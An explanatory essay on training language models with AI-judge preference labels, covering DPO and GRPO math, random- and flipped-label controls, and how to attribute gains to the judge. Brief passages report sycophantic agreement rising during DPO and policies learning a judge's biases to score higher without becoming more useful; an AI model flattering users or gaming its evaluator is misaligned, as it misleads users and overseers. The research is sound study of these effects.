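# Where the Signal Comes From When Language Models Are Trained on AI-Judge Preferences

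## How AI-judge preference training works and what could make it help

A large language model learns in stages. In pre-training, it learns to continue text from a very large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses to users' prompts. Preference training usually comes next. In this stage, the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. People used to supply these labels, but many developers now get them from a second language model, called the judge. The model being trained is called the policy.

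Training on an AI judge's preferences often improves a policy, and there are several possible explanations. The most obvious is that the judge can tell good responses from bad and training passes this ability on, which may be right. But the choice of models that wrote the responses, the rule for pairing responses, and the optimiser's repeated updates to the policy's weights could each improve the policy without any help from the judge. Comparing the policy before and after training cannot separate these effects.

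### Where AI feedback came from

AI feedback grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used a model instead of annotators to compare responses to harmful prompts. They had a model write two responses to each prompt, then had a model answer a multiple-choice question about which was better according to a given written principle. They mixed these answers with human judgements of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it to train the policy. About ten principles in plain English took the place of the tens of thousands of human labels that RLHF typically needs.

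*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI labels work as well as human ones. The team at Google trained one policy with labels from the language model PaLM 2 and another with human labels, then asked people to compare the outputs. On summarisation, evaluators preferred the AI-labelled policy to the SFT baseline 71% of the time and the human-labelled policy to the baseline 73% of the time. When they compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. Part of the advantage over the baseline came from length, since both policies wrote longer summaries, and the figures fell to 59% and 61% after the team corrected for this.

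In another run from that study, Lee and colleagues replaced the large judge with one the same size as the policy. Evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 68% of the time (59% after the length correction), so the judge didn't have to be larger than the policy to improve it. Either judging is easier than writing, or part of the improvement came from something other than the judge's superior knowledge.

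*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a large public dataset of AI feedback. For each of its 63,967 prompts, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote responses. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Pythia-12B. GPT-4 then scored each response, including any it had written itself, from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with all four responses in view at once.

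### One prompt from start to finish

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model, built on Llama 2 70B, as both the policy and its judge. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, sampled with some randomness so that they differed. Given a judge prompt, it then awarded each response up to five points, one per criterion, such as including some relevant information, covering a substantial part of the question, and usefully answering its basic elements. Because the scores varied from run to run, the team scored each response three times and took the average.

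Suppose the four averages are 4.0, 3.7, 3.3 and 2.0. The response with 4.0 becomes the chosen one, the response with 2.0 becomes the rejected one, and the other two are not used. If the highest and lowest scores were equal, the prompt would produce no pair. The first round gave 3,964 preference pairs, and the team trained the policy on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), described below. When GPT-4 compared the new policy with its predecessor, the new policy won 55.5% of the time, lost 11.7% and tied the rest.

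The judge's scores here decided both which two of the four responses were paired and how the pair was labeled. In other processes, a rule or chance picks the two responses, and the judge receives only the finished pair.

A judge either gives a single response a numerical score (pointwise) or picks the better of two responses (pairwise), as defined in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). In a typical pairwise prompt, printed in *RM-OPD* (2026), the judge sees a user's question and two responses, and must concisely compare them on whichever criteria matter for that question, then give a final answer of A or B.

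A known weakness of pairwise verdicts is that the judge may favour a response because of its position. Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. They also used the probabilities the judge gave to each answer as labels, so a label could be 0.6 against 0.4 instead of 1 against 0. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a small study of how to make a model's prose sound less artificial, was stricter and kept only the 307 of 382 pairs on which both passes agreed. With this filter, the judge's inconsistency affects which pairs stay in the dataset as well as how they are labelled.

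Pointwise scores hold more information than pairwise preferences. If a judge scores two responses against the same rubric (a list of weighted criteria), comparing the totals gives the pairwise preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the scores can't be recovered from the preference, because a verdict of "A is better" does not reveal which criteria A met.

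Current recipes keep this outline and add rules. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the developers sampled four responses per prompt from their own fine-tuned models and scored them with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They lacked the resources to collect human preference labels. They ranked the responses by combining the judge's scores with the language of the model's reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the response. The chosen response had to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and their combined scores had to differ by at least 1.0. A policy that improves on such data has learned from both the judge and several hand-written preferences.

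### What the label does during training

DPO trains the policy on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big),\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

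Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The sum is over all $N$ preference pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given the prompt. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. So $h_\theta(x,y)$ is positive when training has made a response more likely and negative when it has made it less likely. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

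The formula comes from two assumptions. One is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The other is that the policy should maximize reward minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference. For the best such policy, the reward of a response equals $\beta\,h(x,y)+c(x)$, where $h$ is that policy's log-ratio to the reference and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels $c(x)$ and leaves the expression inside $\sigma$.

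In DPO, an ordinary label only determines which of the two texts training pushes up and which it pushes down. At the start, the policy equals the reference, both ratios are 1, and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Take $\beta=0.1$ and suppose that after some training the chosen response is $e^2$ times as likely as under the reference and the rejected one is $e^{-3}$ times as likely. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. If the label on the same two texts is reversed, the loss is 0.97 and training pushes in the opposite direction. The loss depends on both texts whichever one is preferred, but not on the size of the judge's score difference. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the update gives a pair more weight when the policy currently ranks the two texts in the wrong order.

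Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses scores instead of pairs. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage of response $i$ is $\hat{A}_i=(r_i-\text{mean}(\mathbf{r}))/\text{std}(\mathbf{r})$, where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scores eight responses per prompt against a rubric, and the training code rescales each score to a reward between 0 and 1. If the eight rewards are 1, 0.75 three times, 0.5 three times and 0.25, the mean is 0.625 and the best response gets an advantage of about 1.7. The advantages stay the same if the judge adds an equal bonus to every response, and the policy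 learns nothing from a prompt if all eight responses get the same score.

### Where an improvement could come from

*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song et al., 2024) divides preference learning into model, data, feedback and algorithm. Training on a judge's preferences needs a finer division, because the judge often shapes the data as well as the feedback. The training signal could come from at least six sources.

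Preference training may help simply because the chosen responses are good. DPO tends to raise the probability of their text, so a policy can learn from it much as it does in SFT. GPT-4 wrote many of the responses in UltraFeedback, and a weak policy might improve by training on them even if the rejected responses were deleted. This explanation can account for less of the improvement when the policy wrote every response itself, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues, because the chosen text is then at best a good sample of what the policy already produces.

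The contrast between two paired responses may teach a model something even when neither is worth imitating. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, bases its preference stage on this idea. Responses that had stopped being useful as examples gave a useful signal again once the developers paired them with worse ones. The signal depends on the quality gap, the difference in true quality between the two responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared methods of picking the two responses before a judge labels them. The base model's mean score on four benchmarks was 0.506. After DPO, random picks added 0.046, one method added only 0.023 and another added 0.137, so the choice of pairs can matter a good deal. Where the gap is wide, a crude rule may find the better response as reliably as a judge does.

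When people credit the judge, they usually mean the direction of the label, that is, which response it marks as better. That direction should matter most when the better response is hard to guess. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports such a case. It sorted responses into positive and negative groups by how they were constructed, without measuring quality, and the verbose responses went into the positive group. But the judge scored the plain response higher on 54.2% of prompts and lower on only 19.9%. Without the judge, those pairs would have trained the policy to favor the verbose responses.

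Training pipelines can also use the judge's scores to choose which pairs the policy is trained on, by pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest, dropping ties or requiring a minimum score gap. The judge could contribute a lot this way even if a rule that takes less compute could have labelled the selected pairs just as well.

Training may have some effects even when the judge's labels carry no information about quality. Updates on a model's own responses might make its output more uniform, or settle it into a format it could already produce. Yuan and colleagues found gains in most categories of task but none in some, such as mathematics and logical reasoning, and took this as a sign that their training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. This pattern is equally consistent with uninformative labels and with an informative judge that picks out good habits. Distinguishing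 the two requires control runs that replace the judge's labels with random ones or with labels from a deliberately wrong rule.

Finally, part of the improvement may come from how it is measured. If the evaluator shares the judge's preference for, say, long or confident answers, a policy can learn that preference and score higher without becoming more useful to anyone else. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) draws on the same list of reward models and judges to label pairs and to compute win rates. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* deliberately treats a single "gold-standard judge" as the truth for both training and evaluation, to keep the experiment controlled. Lee and colleagues used human evaluators, which removes the most direct form of the problem, though their length correction shows that people also have preferences a policy can learn.

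### Why the answer matters

Cost is the plainer reason to use an AI judge. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost about $0.06, covering two passes with the order reversed, against $0.67 for a human one. The number of judgements needed depends on how a method uses the judge. Labelling a ready-made pair takes one comparison, or two with the order swapped. Selecting pairs by score means scoring every candidate, which for UltraFeedback came to 255,864 responses. GRPO needs a fresh score for every response the policy writes. With the batch of 128 responses and the 1,000 training steps in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, one run needs roughly 128,000 judgements, if each step uses one batch. If most of the benefit comes from the contrast between responses, a developer could skip the judge and label each pair by a rule about which model wrote which response.

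Licences can also limit the choice of judge. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, rule out GPT, Claude and Llama models for building the training data of their Japanese models, because the terms of use conflict, or may conflict, with their plans for open release. A team in that position has a practical need to know whether a merely adequate open judge will do.

The other reason concerns values. Constitutional AI was meant to let a developer write a short list of principles and use a judge to train the policy to follow them. That works only to the extent that the judge's verdicts affect what the policy learns. If most of the gain comes from the chosen texts or from the pairing, rewriting the principles would change little, and the policy would take on the values of the models that wrote the responses.

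*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for human annotators. They can extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. A judge prompted with a developer's principles fits the first role best. It could perhaps fill the second, but it doesn't obviously fit the third. In statistical terms, the judge's probability of preferring one response replaces the human probability (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). This leaves open how well the two match and how the judge's bias affects the policy.

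Some evidence suggests that the labelling method affects more than general quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the preference data of Olmo 3, which includes 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 125,000 pairs in which the chosen response always came from a large model (Qwen3-32B) and the rejected one from a very small model (Qwen3-0.6B). Sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with what the user says, more than doubled during the 7B model's DPO stage. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less of it than training on the large-against-small pairs alone. However, the two sets came from different pipelines, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the judge's verdicts from the effect of the responses.

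## What random, flipped and unscored labels can show

To isolate the effect of the judge's verdicts, researchers train another policy on the same data with one change. In a random-label control, they keep every prompt and both responses in each preference pair, but pick at random which response is labeled as chosen. If that policy improves as much as the one trained on the judge's labels, the verdicts probably contributed little. How much a policy should improve with random labels depends on the loss function, though, and for DPO researchers can derive it in a few lines of algebra.

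### Coin flips under DPO

Take one prompt $x$ with two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and call the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss the margin:

$$m=\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_1)-h_\theta(x,y_2)\big]$$

The margin starts at zero and becomes positive when training favours $y_1$ over $y_2$. Let $p$ be the probability that the label marks $y_1$ as chosen. Averaged over the label, the pair's loss and the slope of that loss are

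$$L(m)=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad \frac{dL}{dm}=\sigma(m)-p$$

At the start $\sigma(0)=1/2$, so the slope is $1/2-p$. A judge that always prefers $y_1$ has $p=1$, so the slope is $-1/2$ and training raises the margin. A fair coin has $p=1/2$ and a slope of zero, because the push towards $y_1$ on heads cancels the push towards $y_2$ on tails. The expected gradient for the policy's weights is this slope times the gradient of $m$, so it is zero too.

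When a coin flip decides each label, the slope of the expected loss is negative below $m=0$ and positive above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest at $m=0$, where training began, and its value there is $\log 2$, or 0.69. In the earlier worked example, the margin was 0.5 and the loss was 0.47 under one label and 0.97 under the reverse. Those average 0.72, which is higher than the starting loss of 0.69.

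A margin of zero only fixes the two responses relative to each other. Both could become twice as likely, or half as likely, and $m$ would stay at zero. A theorem from earlier work, which Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) adopt in *Differential Information*, rules this out in the ideal case where the dataset is large enough to cover every possible response. Preference training then amounts to fitting the distribution over responses that the labels imply. Coin-flip labels imply that all responses are equally good, so the ratio of policy probability to reference probability must be the same for every response. Since probabilities sum to one, that ratio is 1 and the best policy is the reference model itself. Real datasets cover a tiny part of the possible responses, and nothing in the loss stops the policy from drifting on the rest.

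An actual run also differs from the average over coin tosses because each pair normally gets one toss and keeps that label throughout training. At the start, every pair pushes on the weights with the same force whichever way its label points, so 10,000 random labels leave an imbalance of about 100 pushes in one direction or the other, while consistent labels could add up to 10,000. The resulting policy is roughly the untrained model plus a random disturbance. Over several passes through the data, the policy can also memorise the random labels, which lowers the training loss and may well make the policy worse.

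### Reversing only some of the labels

Researchers can also reverse a random share $e$ of the judge's labels. The new label marks $y_1$ as chosen if the old one did and nobody flipped it, or if the old one did not and somebody did. Its probability is therefore

$$p'=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=p\,(1-2e)+e,\qquad p'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the same expression for models that score individual steps of reasoning. Under DPO, this means the initial signal is multiplied by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped. Flipping 10% of the labels leaves 80% of the signal, flipping 25% leaves 50%, flipping 50% leaves none, and flipping all of them reverses it.

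The individual pushes do not shrink, however, so the noise in the gradient stays about the same. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, or four times as many when a quarter of the labels are wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a loss that removes the effect of random flips on average, and reports that it tolerates noisy labels better than plain DPO on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. No such correction can work at $e=0.5$, because the labels carry no signal.

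Flips also change where training settles. With a judge that always prefers $y_1$, the clean loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum. With flips, the expected loss has a minimum at a margin of $m=\log((1-e)/e)$, which is 2.2 for 10% flips and 1.1 for 25%. A few wrong labels can therefore limit overtraining. A run with 10% of its labels flipped might match or beat the clean run even though most of the improvement came from the judge's verdicts. Flipping 50% and then 100% of the labels is a safer test of whether their direction matters.

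### Losses that also reward imitation

Many recipes add an SFT term to the DPO loss, so that the policy also learns to write the chosen response. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) uses the form $\ell^{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,\ell^{\text{SFT}}$ to train a model that writes judgements, with $\alpha$ setting the weight of the imitation. Under coin flips the DPO part of such a loss still averages to zero at the start. The SFT part averages to

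$$-\tfrac12\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\tfrac12\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)$$

and this pushes both responses up. If a strong model wrote them and the policy is weak, the policy will improve by imitating the pair, and it makes little difference that the labels were random. A large gain from random labels under this loss may therefore show only that the text was good.

The result changes when the policy wrote the responses itself. Imitating its own unfiltered samples produces an average update of zero. The samples appear in proportion to their probabilities, and raising each probability in that proportion would raise their sum, which must stay at one. Random labels plus imitation should therefore again have no effect at the start of training. Filtering can restore the gain, even with random labels. If the developers dropped responses that were cut off or in the wrong language, the remaining samples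 are better than the policy's average.

### The expected gain from picking the better of two

The algebra so far covers what labels do to the loss. How much they can improve quality depends on the responses as well. Suppose each response has a true quality, and the two in a pair differ by a gap. Choosing between them at random yields, on average, the midpoint of the two qualities. Always choosing the better one yields the midpoint plus half the gap. A label that is right with probability $q$ yields

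$$q\cdot\Big(\text{mid}+\frac{|\text{gap}|}{2}\Big)+(1-q)\cdot\Big(\text{mid}-\frac{|\text{gap}|}{2}\Big)=\text{mid}+|\text{gap}|\,\big(q-\tfrac12\big)$$

Averaged over all pairs, the expected gain from using the labels is $\mathbb{E}\big[|\text{gap}|\times(q-\tfrac12)\big]$.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) state this formula for two responses sampled from the same policy. They write it as the policy's "quality diversity" (the mean gap) multiplied by the judge's gap-weighted ranking skill above chance. They add that average quality rises by half the step size times this gain in an idealised reinforcement learning update with a small step, where each response's reward is its chance of beating another sample. They present this result as the mechanism behind their method, but do not claim that it guarantees improvement in practical GRPO runs.

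According to the formula, improvement can stop in three ways. The policy's responses can become equally good, which leaves no gap in quality between them. The judge can lose the ability to tell better responses from worse ones. Or the policy can start producing responses that the judge wrongly prefers, which makes the skill factor negative. A judge that improved the policy in the first hundred steps may therefore have no effect, or make it worse, over the next thousand.

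Accuracy matters more on pairs with a larger gap. In an invented dataset, half the pairs have a gap of 1.8 and the judge is right on 95% of them, while the other half have a gap of 0.2 and the judge is right on 65%. The gain is $0.5\times(1.8\times0.45+0.2\times0.15)=0.42$, but the mean gap of 1.0 and mean accuracy of 0.80 would suggest only 0.30. A plain accuracy rate understates this judge because it counts a mistake on a near-tie as heavily as a mistake on a clear case.

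### The judge's share

A simpler invented example shows how much the choice of control affects the answer. Suppose the gap is 1.0 in every pair. The judge's labels are right 80% of the time, source labels (assigned by a rule about which model wrote each response) 70%, and coin flips 50%.

| Labels | Accuracy | Expected gain | Judge's share against this control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.80 | 0.30 | |
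| Source labels | 0.70 | 0.20 | one third |
| Coin flips | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |

The last column follows from

$$\text{judge's share}=\frac{G_{\text{judge}}-G_{\text{control}}}{G_{\text{judge}}}$$

where each $G$ is a trained policy's improvement over the untrained model. Both answers in the table are correct. Against coin flips the judge accounts for the whole gain, since random labels achieve nothing. Against source labels it accounts for a third, because a rule that needs no judge would have produced the other two thirds. A claim that "the judge contributed 40%" is incomplete until it names the control.

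The judge's share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. If the coin-flip run makes the policy worse, the share measured against it exceeds 100%. Against fully flipped labels, which should give a gain of $-0.30$ here, the share would be 200%, which has no sensible meaning. If source labels produce a larger gain than the judge's labels, the share measured against them is negative. When the judged run barely improves the policy, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so the share can take any value.

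### What each control holds fixed

Most disputes about random-label results come down to what else changed between the runs. The table sets this out for the usual controls.

| Control run | Same as in the judged run | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip on judge-selected pairs | Prompts, texts, choice of pairs | Direction of the labels |
| Coin flip on random pairs | Prompts, pool of candidate responses | Choice of pairs and direction |
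| Full flip | Prompts, texts, choice of pairs | Every label points the other way |
| Shuffled scores | Candidate responses, set of scores | Which response has which score |
| Source labels | Prompts, texts, choice of pairs | A rule about the writer replaces the judge |
| Equal-quality pairs | Judge and labelling method | Quality gap close to zero |
| SFT on the chosen response | Chosen texts | No rejected texts, no contrast |

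Randomizing the labels does not remove the judge's influence from preference data if the judge also selected the responses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes building preference data for Japanese models by sampling several candidates per prompt, scoring them with gpt-oss-120b, and looking for pairs with large score differences. The highest-scoring candidate became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Random labels on those pairs would erase the judge's verdict, but the judge would still have decided which two responses the policy trains on and, if the developers drop pairs with close scores, which prompts. When candidates tied, the developers could keep up to two rejected responses for one chosen response. A separate coin toss for each of those pairs could make the same response chosen in one and rejected in the other, which never happened in the original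 data. Using one toss per prompt avoids this.

Labeling random pairs by coin flip removes the judge's selection of pairs as well as its labels. Under plain DPO, this run and the coin-flip run on judge-selected pairs should both end near the untrained model. If the run on judge-selected pairs does clearly better, selection is helping through something other than the labels, perhaps because the developers kept only prompts on which the candidates differ.

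The opposite experiment varies the pairing and keeps the judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares random pairs with pairs picked by an active-learning rule, using the same judge and the same number of labels per round. Its policies generate new candidates every round, so the two runs start from the same model but then train on different texts. The comparison therefore measures the selection rule together with all its later effects on training. A fixed, offline set of candidates would isolate the effect of the pairing better, but would be less like how developers train such models.

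Fully flipped labels are the harshest test of whether the direction of the judge's preferences matters. A judged run and its flipped counterpart train on the same texts and start with gradients of equal size and opposite sign. If both improve, some of the improvement doesn't depend on which response the judge preferred. Half the sum of the two gains roughly estimates this common part, and half the difference estimates the effect of direction. For example, if the judged run gained 6 points and the flipped run gained 2, then 4 points would be common and 2 would come from direction. The estimate gets worse as training goes on, because making good text less likely can damage a policy in ways that making bad text less likely does not.

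Shuffling keeps the judge's scores but removes their connection to the responses. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) applies this to weights that come from human preferences. The study randomly reassigned the weights among responses to the same prompt, ten times for each of four combinations of model and dataset, and trained with the pipeline otherwise unchanged. In every combination, the genuine weights raised the preference margin more than any of the ten reassignments did. This would happen by chance one time in eleven in a single setting, and about once in 15,000 in four independent settings. All forty shuffled runs also predicted human-written responses less well than a run with equal weights. Shuffling separates the information in the weights from the effect of their being unequal, which a comparison between genuine and equal weights would not do.

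*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) trains on 251,334 moral annotations and runs the same pipeline on permuted labels as a control with equal "optimization pressure". The paper describes the permuted data as carrying "minimal information". They still carry some, because permuting the labels doesn't change how often each one occurs. If 70% of the annotations condemned an action, a model trained on the permuted labels could still learn to condemn most actions.

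With AI judges, the timing of the shuffle matters. Shuffling a prompt's scores before pairing the highest with the lowest produces a random pair with a random label, so the judge no longer influences which responses are paired or which one is labeled better. GRPO has no pairing step. Shuffling scores within a group leaves the same set of advantages, and the updates start out about as large as before. A random-reward control draws new rewards, so it can also change their spread.

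Source labels rank two responses by which model wrote each one, which developers already know, instead of using a judge. In delta learning, for example, a stronger model supplies the chosen response and a weaker one the rejected response. This works only if different models wrote the two responses. The judged run and the source-label run differ only on pairs where the labels disagree. In the invented example, those are 38% of the pairs if the judge and the source labels make mistakes independently, and the judge is right on 63% of them. The judge's whole advantage of 0.10 comes from these pairs, so they are the ones to send to human annotators when money is short.

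Equal-quality pairs set the other factor of the product to zero. The judge's labels on these pairs contain no information about quality, however accurate it is on others, so the gain should vanish. If a policy trained on such pairs still improves, either training helped without any quality signal, the pairs were not really equal, or the evaluator favors the same features as the judge. Unequal pairs are hard to rule out because quality has to be measured, and two responses that both score 4 out of 5 can differ a good deal.

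SFT on the chosen response removes the rejected text and the contrast with it. It does not remove the judge, who still decided which text the policy imitates. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, work out exactly how much this can achieve when the policy wrote both responses. In the ideal case, the new policy's win rate against the old one is

$$0.5+2\,\mathrm{Var}[\text{average preference}]$$

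where a response's average preference is its chance of beating another sample from the same policy, and the variance is over the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good and half are bad, and the labels always favour the good ones. A good response wins 75% of its comparisons and a bad one 25%, counting a tie as half a win. The variance is 0.0625 and the win rate 0.625.

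A second theorem in the same work covers any rule for selecting the data. In this example, it gives a true win rate of 0.575 for labels that are right 80% of the time and 0.5, or no gain, for coin flips. So the gain from SFT on the chosen response depends on label accuracy in the same proportion as in the product formula. Measuring the value of the text alone requires SFT with random labels, and the result is interesting mainly when another model wrote the text.

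### Crossing the pairing with the labelling

Because the gap and the accuracy multiply, the gain can't be divided uniquely between the choice of pairs and the choice of labels. A two-by-two design shows this with four runs from the same pool of candidates. Two runs use random pairs and two use judge-selected pairs, with coin-flip labels in one run of each kind and the judge's labels in the other. In the invented figures below, random pairs have a gap of 0.5, selected pairs have a gap of 1.0, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

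| | Random pairs | Judge-selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip labels | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's labels | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right adds 0.30, but the credit each change gets depends on the order. If the labels change first, they add 0.15 and the better pairing then adds another 0.15, so each seems to deserve half the credit. If the pairing changes first, it adds nothing and the labels then add 0.30, so the labels seem to deserve all of it. Measuring each contribution by removing it from the finished process gives 100% for the labels and 50% for the pairing, which sum to 150%. The excess comes from the interaction, the extra gain that appears only when good labels are combined with wide gaps. Reporting one of these numbers without the other three runs means choosing an order, perhaps without noticing.

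Once a judge has scored all the candidates, the same scores can label the random pairs, so the design adds only training runs. The labels' real accuracy will differ between random and selected pairs. Wide gaps are easier to judge, which favours the selected pairs, but the highest and lowest scores in a group also tend to include the judge's largest errors. A second judge, or a few hundred human labels on each kind of pair, would measure the difference.

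The coin-flip cells can also be non-zero. If the loss has an imitation term, or the responses come from a stronger model, the top row shows what the texts contribute without any verdict. If that row were 0.10 and 0.12, for example, most of the labels' contribution would still be the difference between the top and bottom rows, but the judge's share would no longer be 100%.

### Judges that give everything the same score

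When a judge gives every response in a group the same score, that score cancels out of the GRPO advantages and the judge contributes no training signal. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove a version of this for rewards that combine a judge with an automatic test. They train a model to write reasoning that a second, frozen model uses to produce code. Half of the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the frozen model's success rate.

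Let $s_i$ be the success rate with reasoning $i$ and $s_0$ the rate without any reasoning. If the judge gives every response in the group the score $c$, the expected reward is

$$0.5\,s_i+0.5\,c\,(s_i-s_0)=0.5\,(1+c)\,s_i-0.5\,c\,s_0$$

The last term is the same for the whole group, so it drops out. The factor $0.5(1+c)$ is positive and also the same for every response, so with a constant score the responses rank by $s_i$, as they would with the tests alone.

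The team came close to this case in practice. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct served as the judge, it gave the top score of 1.0 to 573 of 600 logged samples. The policy trained with it averaged 51.5% on four code benchmarks, against 52.3% for training on test results alone. With a reward model that the team had trained to tell sound reasoning from subtly damaged reasoning, the average was 54.9%. The saturated judge was an accidental control, since the reward had the same form in the two runs that used a quality score and only the information in that score differed. An informative score therefore added about 3 points, for one policy on one kind of task.

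A nearly constant score can do more harm when the judge supplies the whole reward. Standard GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so a small gap between scores can have as much effect as a large one. If seven of eight responses score 1.0 and one scores 0.9, the low one gets an advantage of about $-2.6$, the same as if it had scored 0. A careless deduction by the judge then moves the policy as much as a real failure would. The version of GRPO that Motwani and colleagues use leaves out the division, so small differences in score stay small. How often a judge's scores differ within a group is worth checking before crediting or blaming the judge.

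### Seeds, paired intervals and an independent evaluator

The result of a coin-flip control depends on both the coin tosses that set the labels and the ordinary randomness of training, such as the order of the data. Repeating only the training with the same labels would not show how much the result varies with the tosses. Using several sets of labels and several training seeds gives a more representative estimate of the effect of random labels.

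Training noise can be large enough to hide the effect of better preferences. Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b with reinforcement learning, using either preference models estimated from data or the exact preference model also used for evaluation. In one setting on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the policy trained on an estimated preference model won 70.5% of comparisons with the starting model, while the policy trained on the exact one won only 42.0%. Someone who had run only those two policies would have concluded that perfect labels do harm. Across all their reinforcement learning runs, lower training loss went with a higher win rate, but the source of the preferences predicted almost none of the variation in win rate. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend multiple seeds. Their supervised fine-tuning results were much closer to theory, so the problem may be smaller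 for simpler methods.

They also show that a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate, because the policy can get better at ranking the training pairs while also becoming more likely to write bad responses that aren't in the data. Controls should therefore compare the quality of the policies' responses. If researchers pick each run's best checkpoint by win rate, they should give the control run as many checkpoints to pick from as the run trained on the judge's labels.

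The number of test prompts limits what a comparison can detect. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* reports a win rate of 0.833 on 24 held-out comparisons after its first round of DPO on 89 judged pairs, with a 95% interval of 0.708 to 0.938. This is good evidence that the policy improved, but if a control had a true win rate of 0.72, that rate would also fall within the interval.

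Testing both policies on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed to measure the difference between them. Suppose the judged run beats a fixed opponent on 60% of prompts and the control beats it on 57%. With a separate set of prompts for each policy, a standard error of 1.5 points on the difference requires about 2,200 prompts per set. If both policies are tested on the same prompts and have the same outcome on four out of five, about 900 are enough. The confidence interval for the difference should then be calculated from the per-prompt differences, and the interval for the judge's share of the gain should come from resampling the data and recomputing the whole ratio each time. If the judged gain is 6 points and the control's is 4, with independent standard errors of 1.5 points each, the judge's share is one third, with an approximate 95% interval from below zero to about 0.9.

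All of this assumes that the evaluator did not also supply the labels. In the invented example with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, suppose the judge is also used to measure quality, and the gap is still 1.0. The judge's labels always match its own measurements, so their gain is 0.50. If the judge and the source labels make mistakes independently, they agree on 62% of pairs, and the source labels' gain is 0.12. The judge's share rises from one third to 76%, although neither policy has changed.

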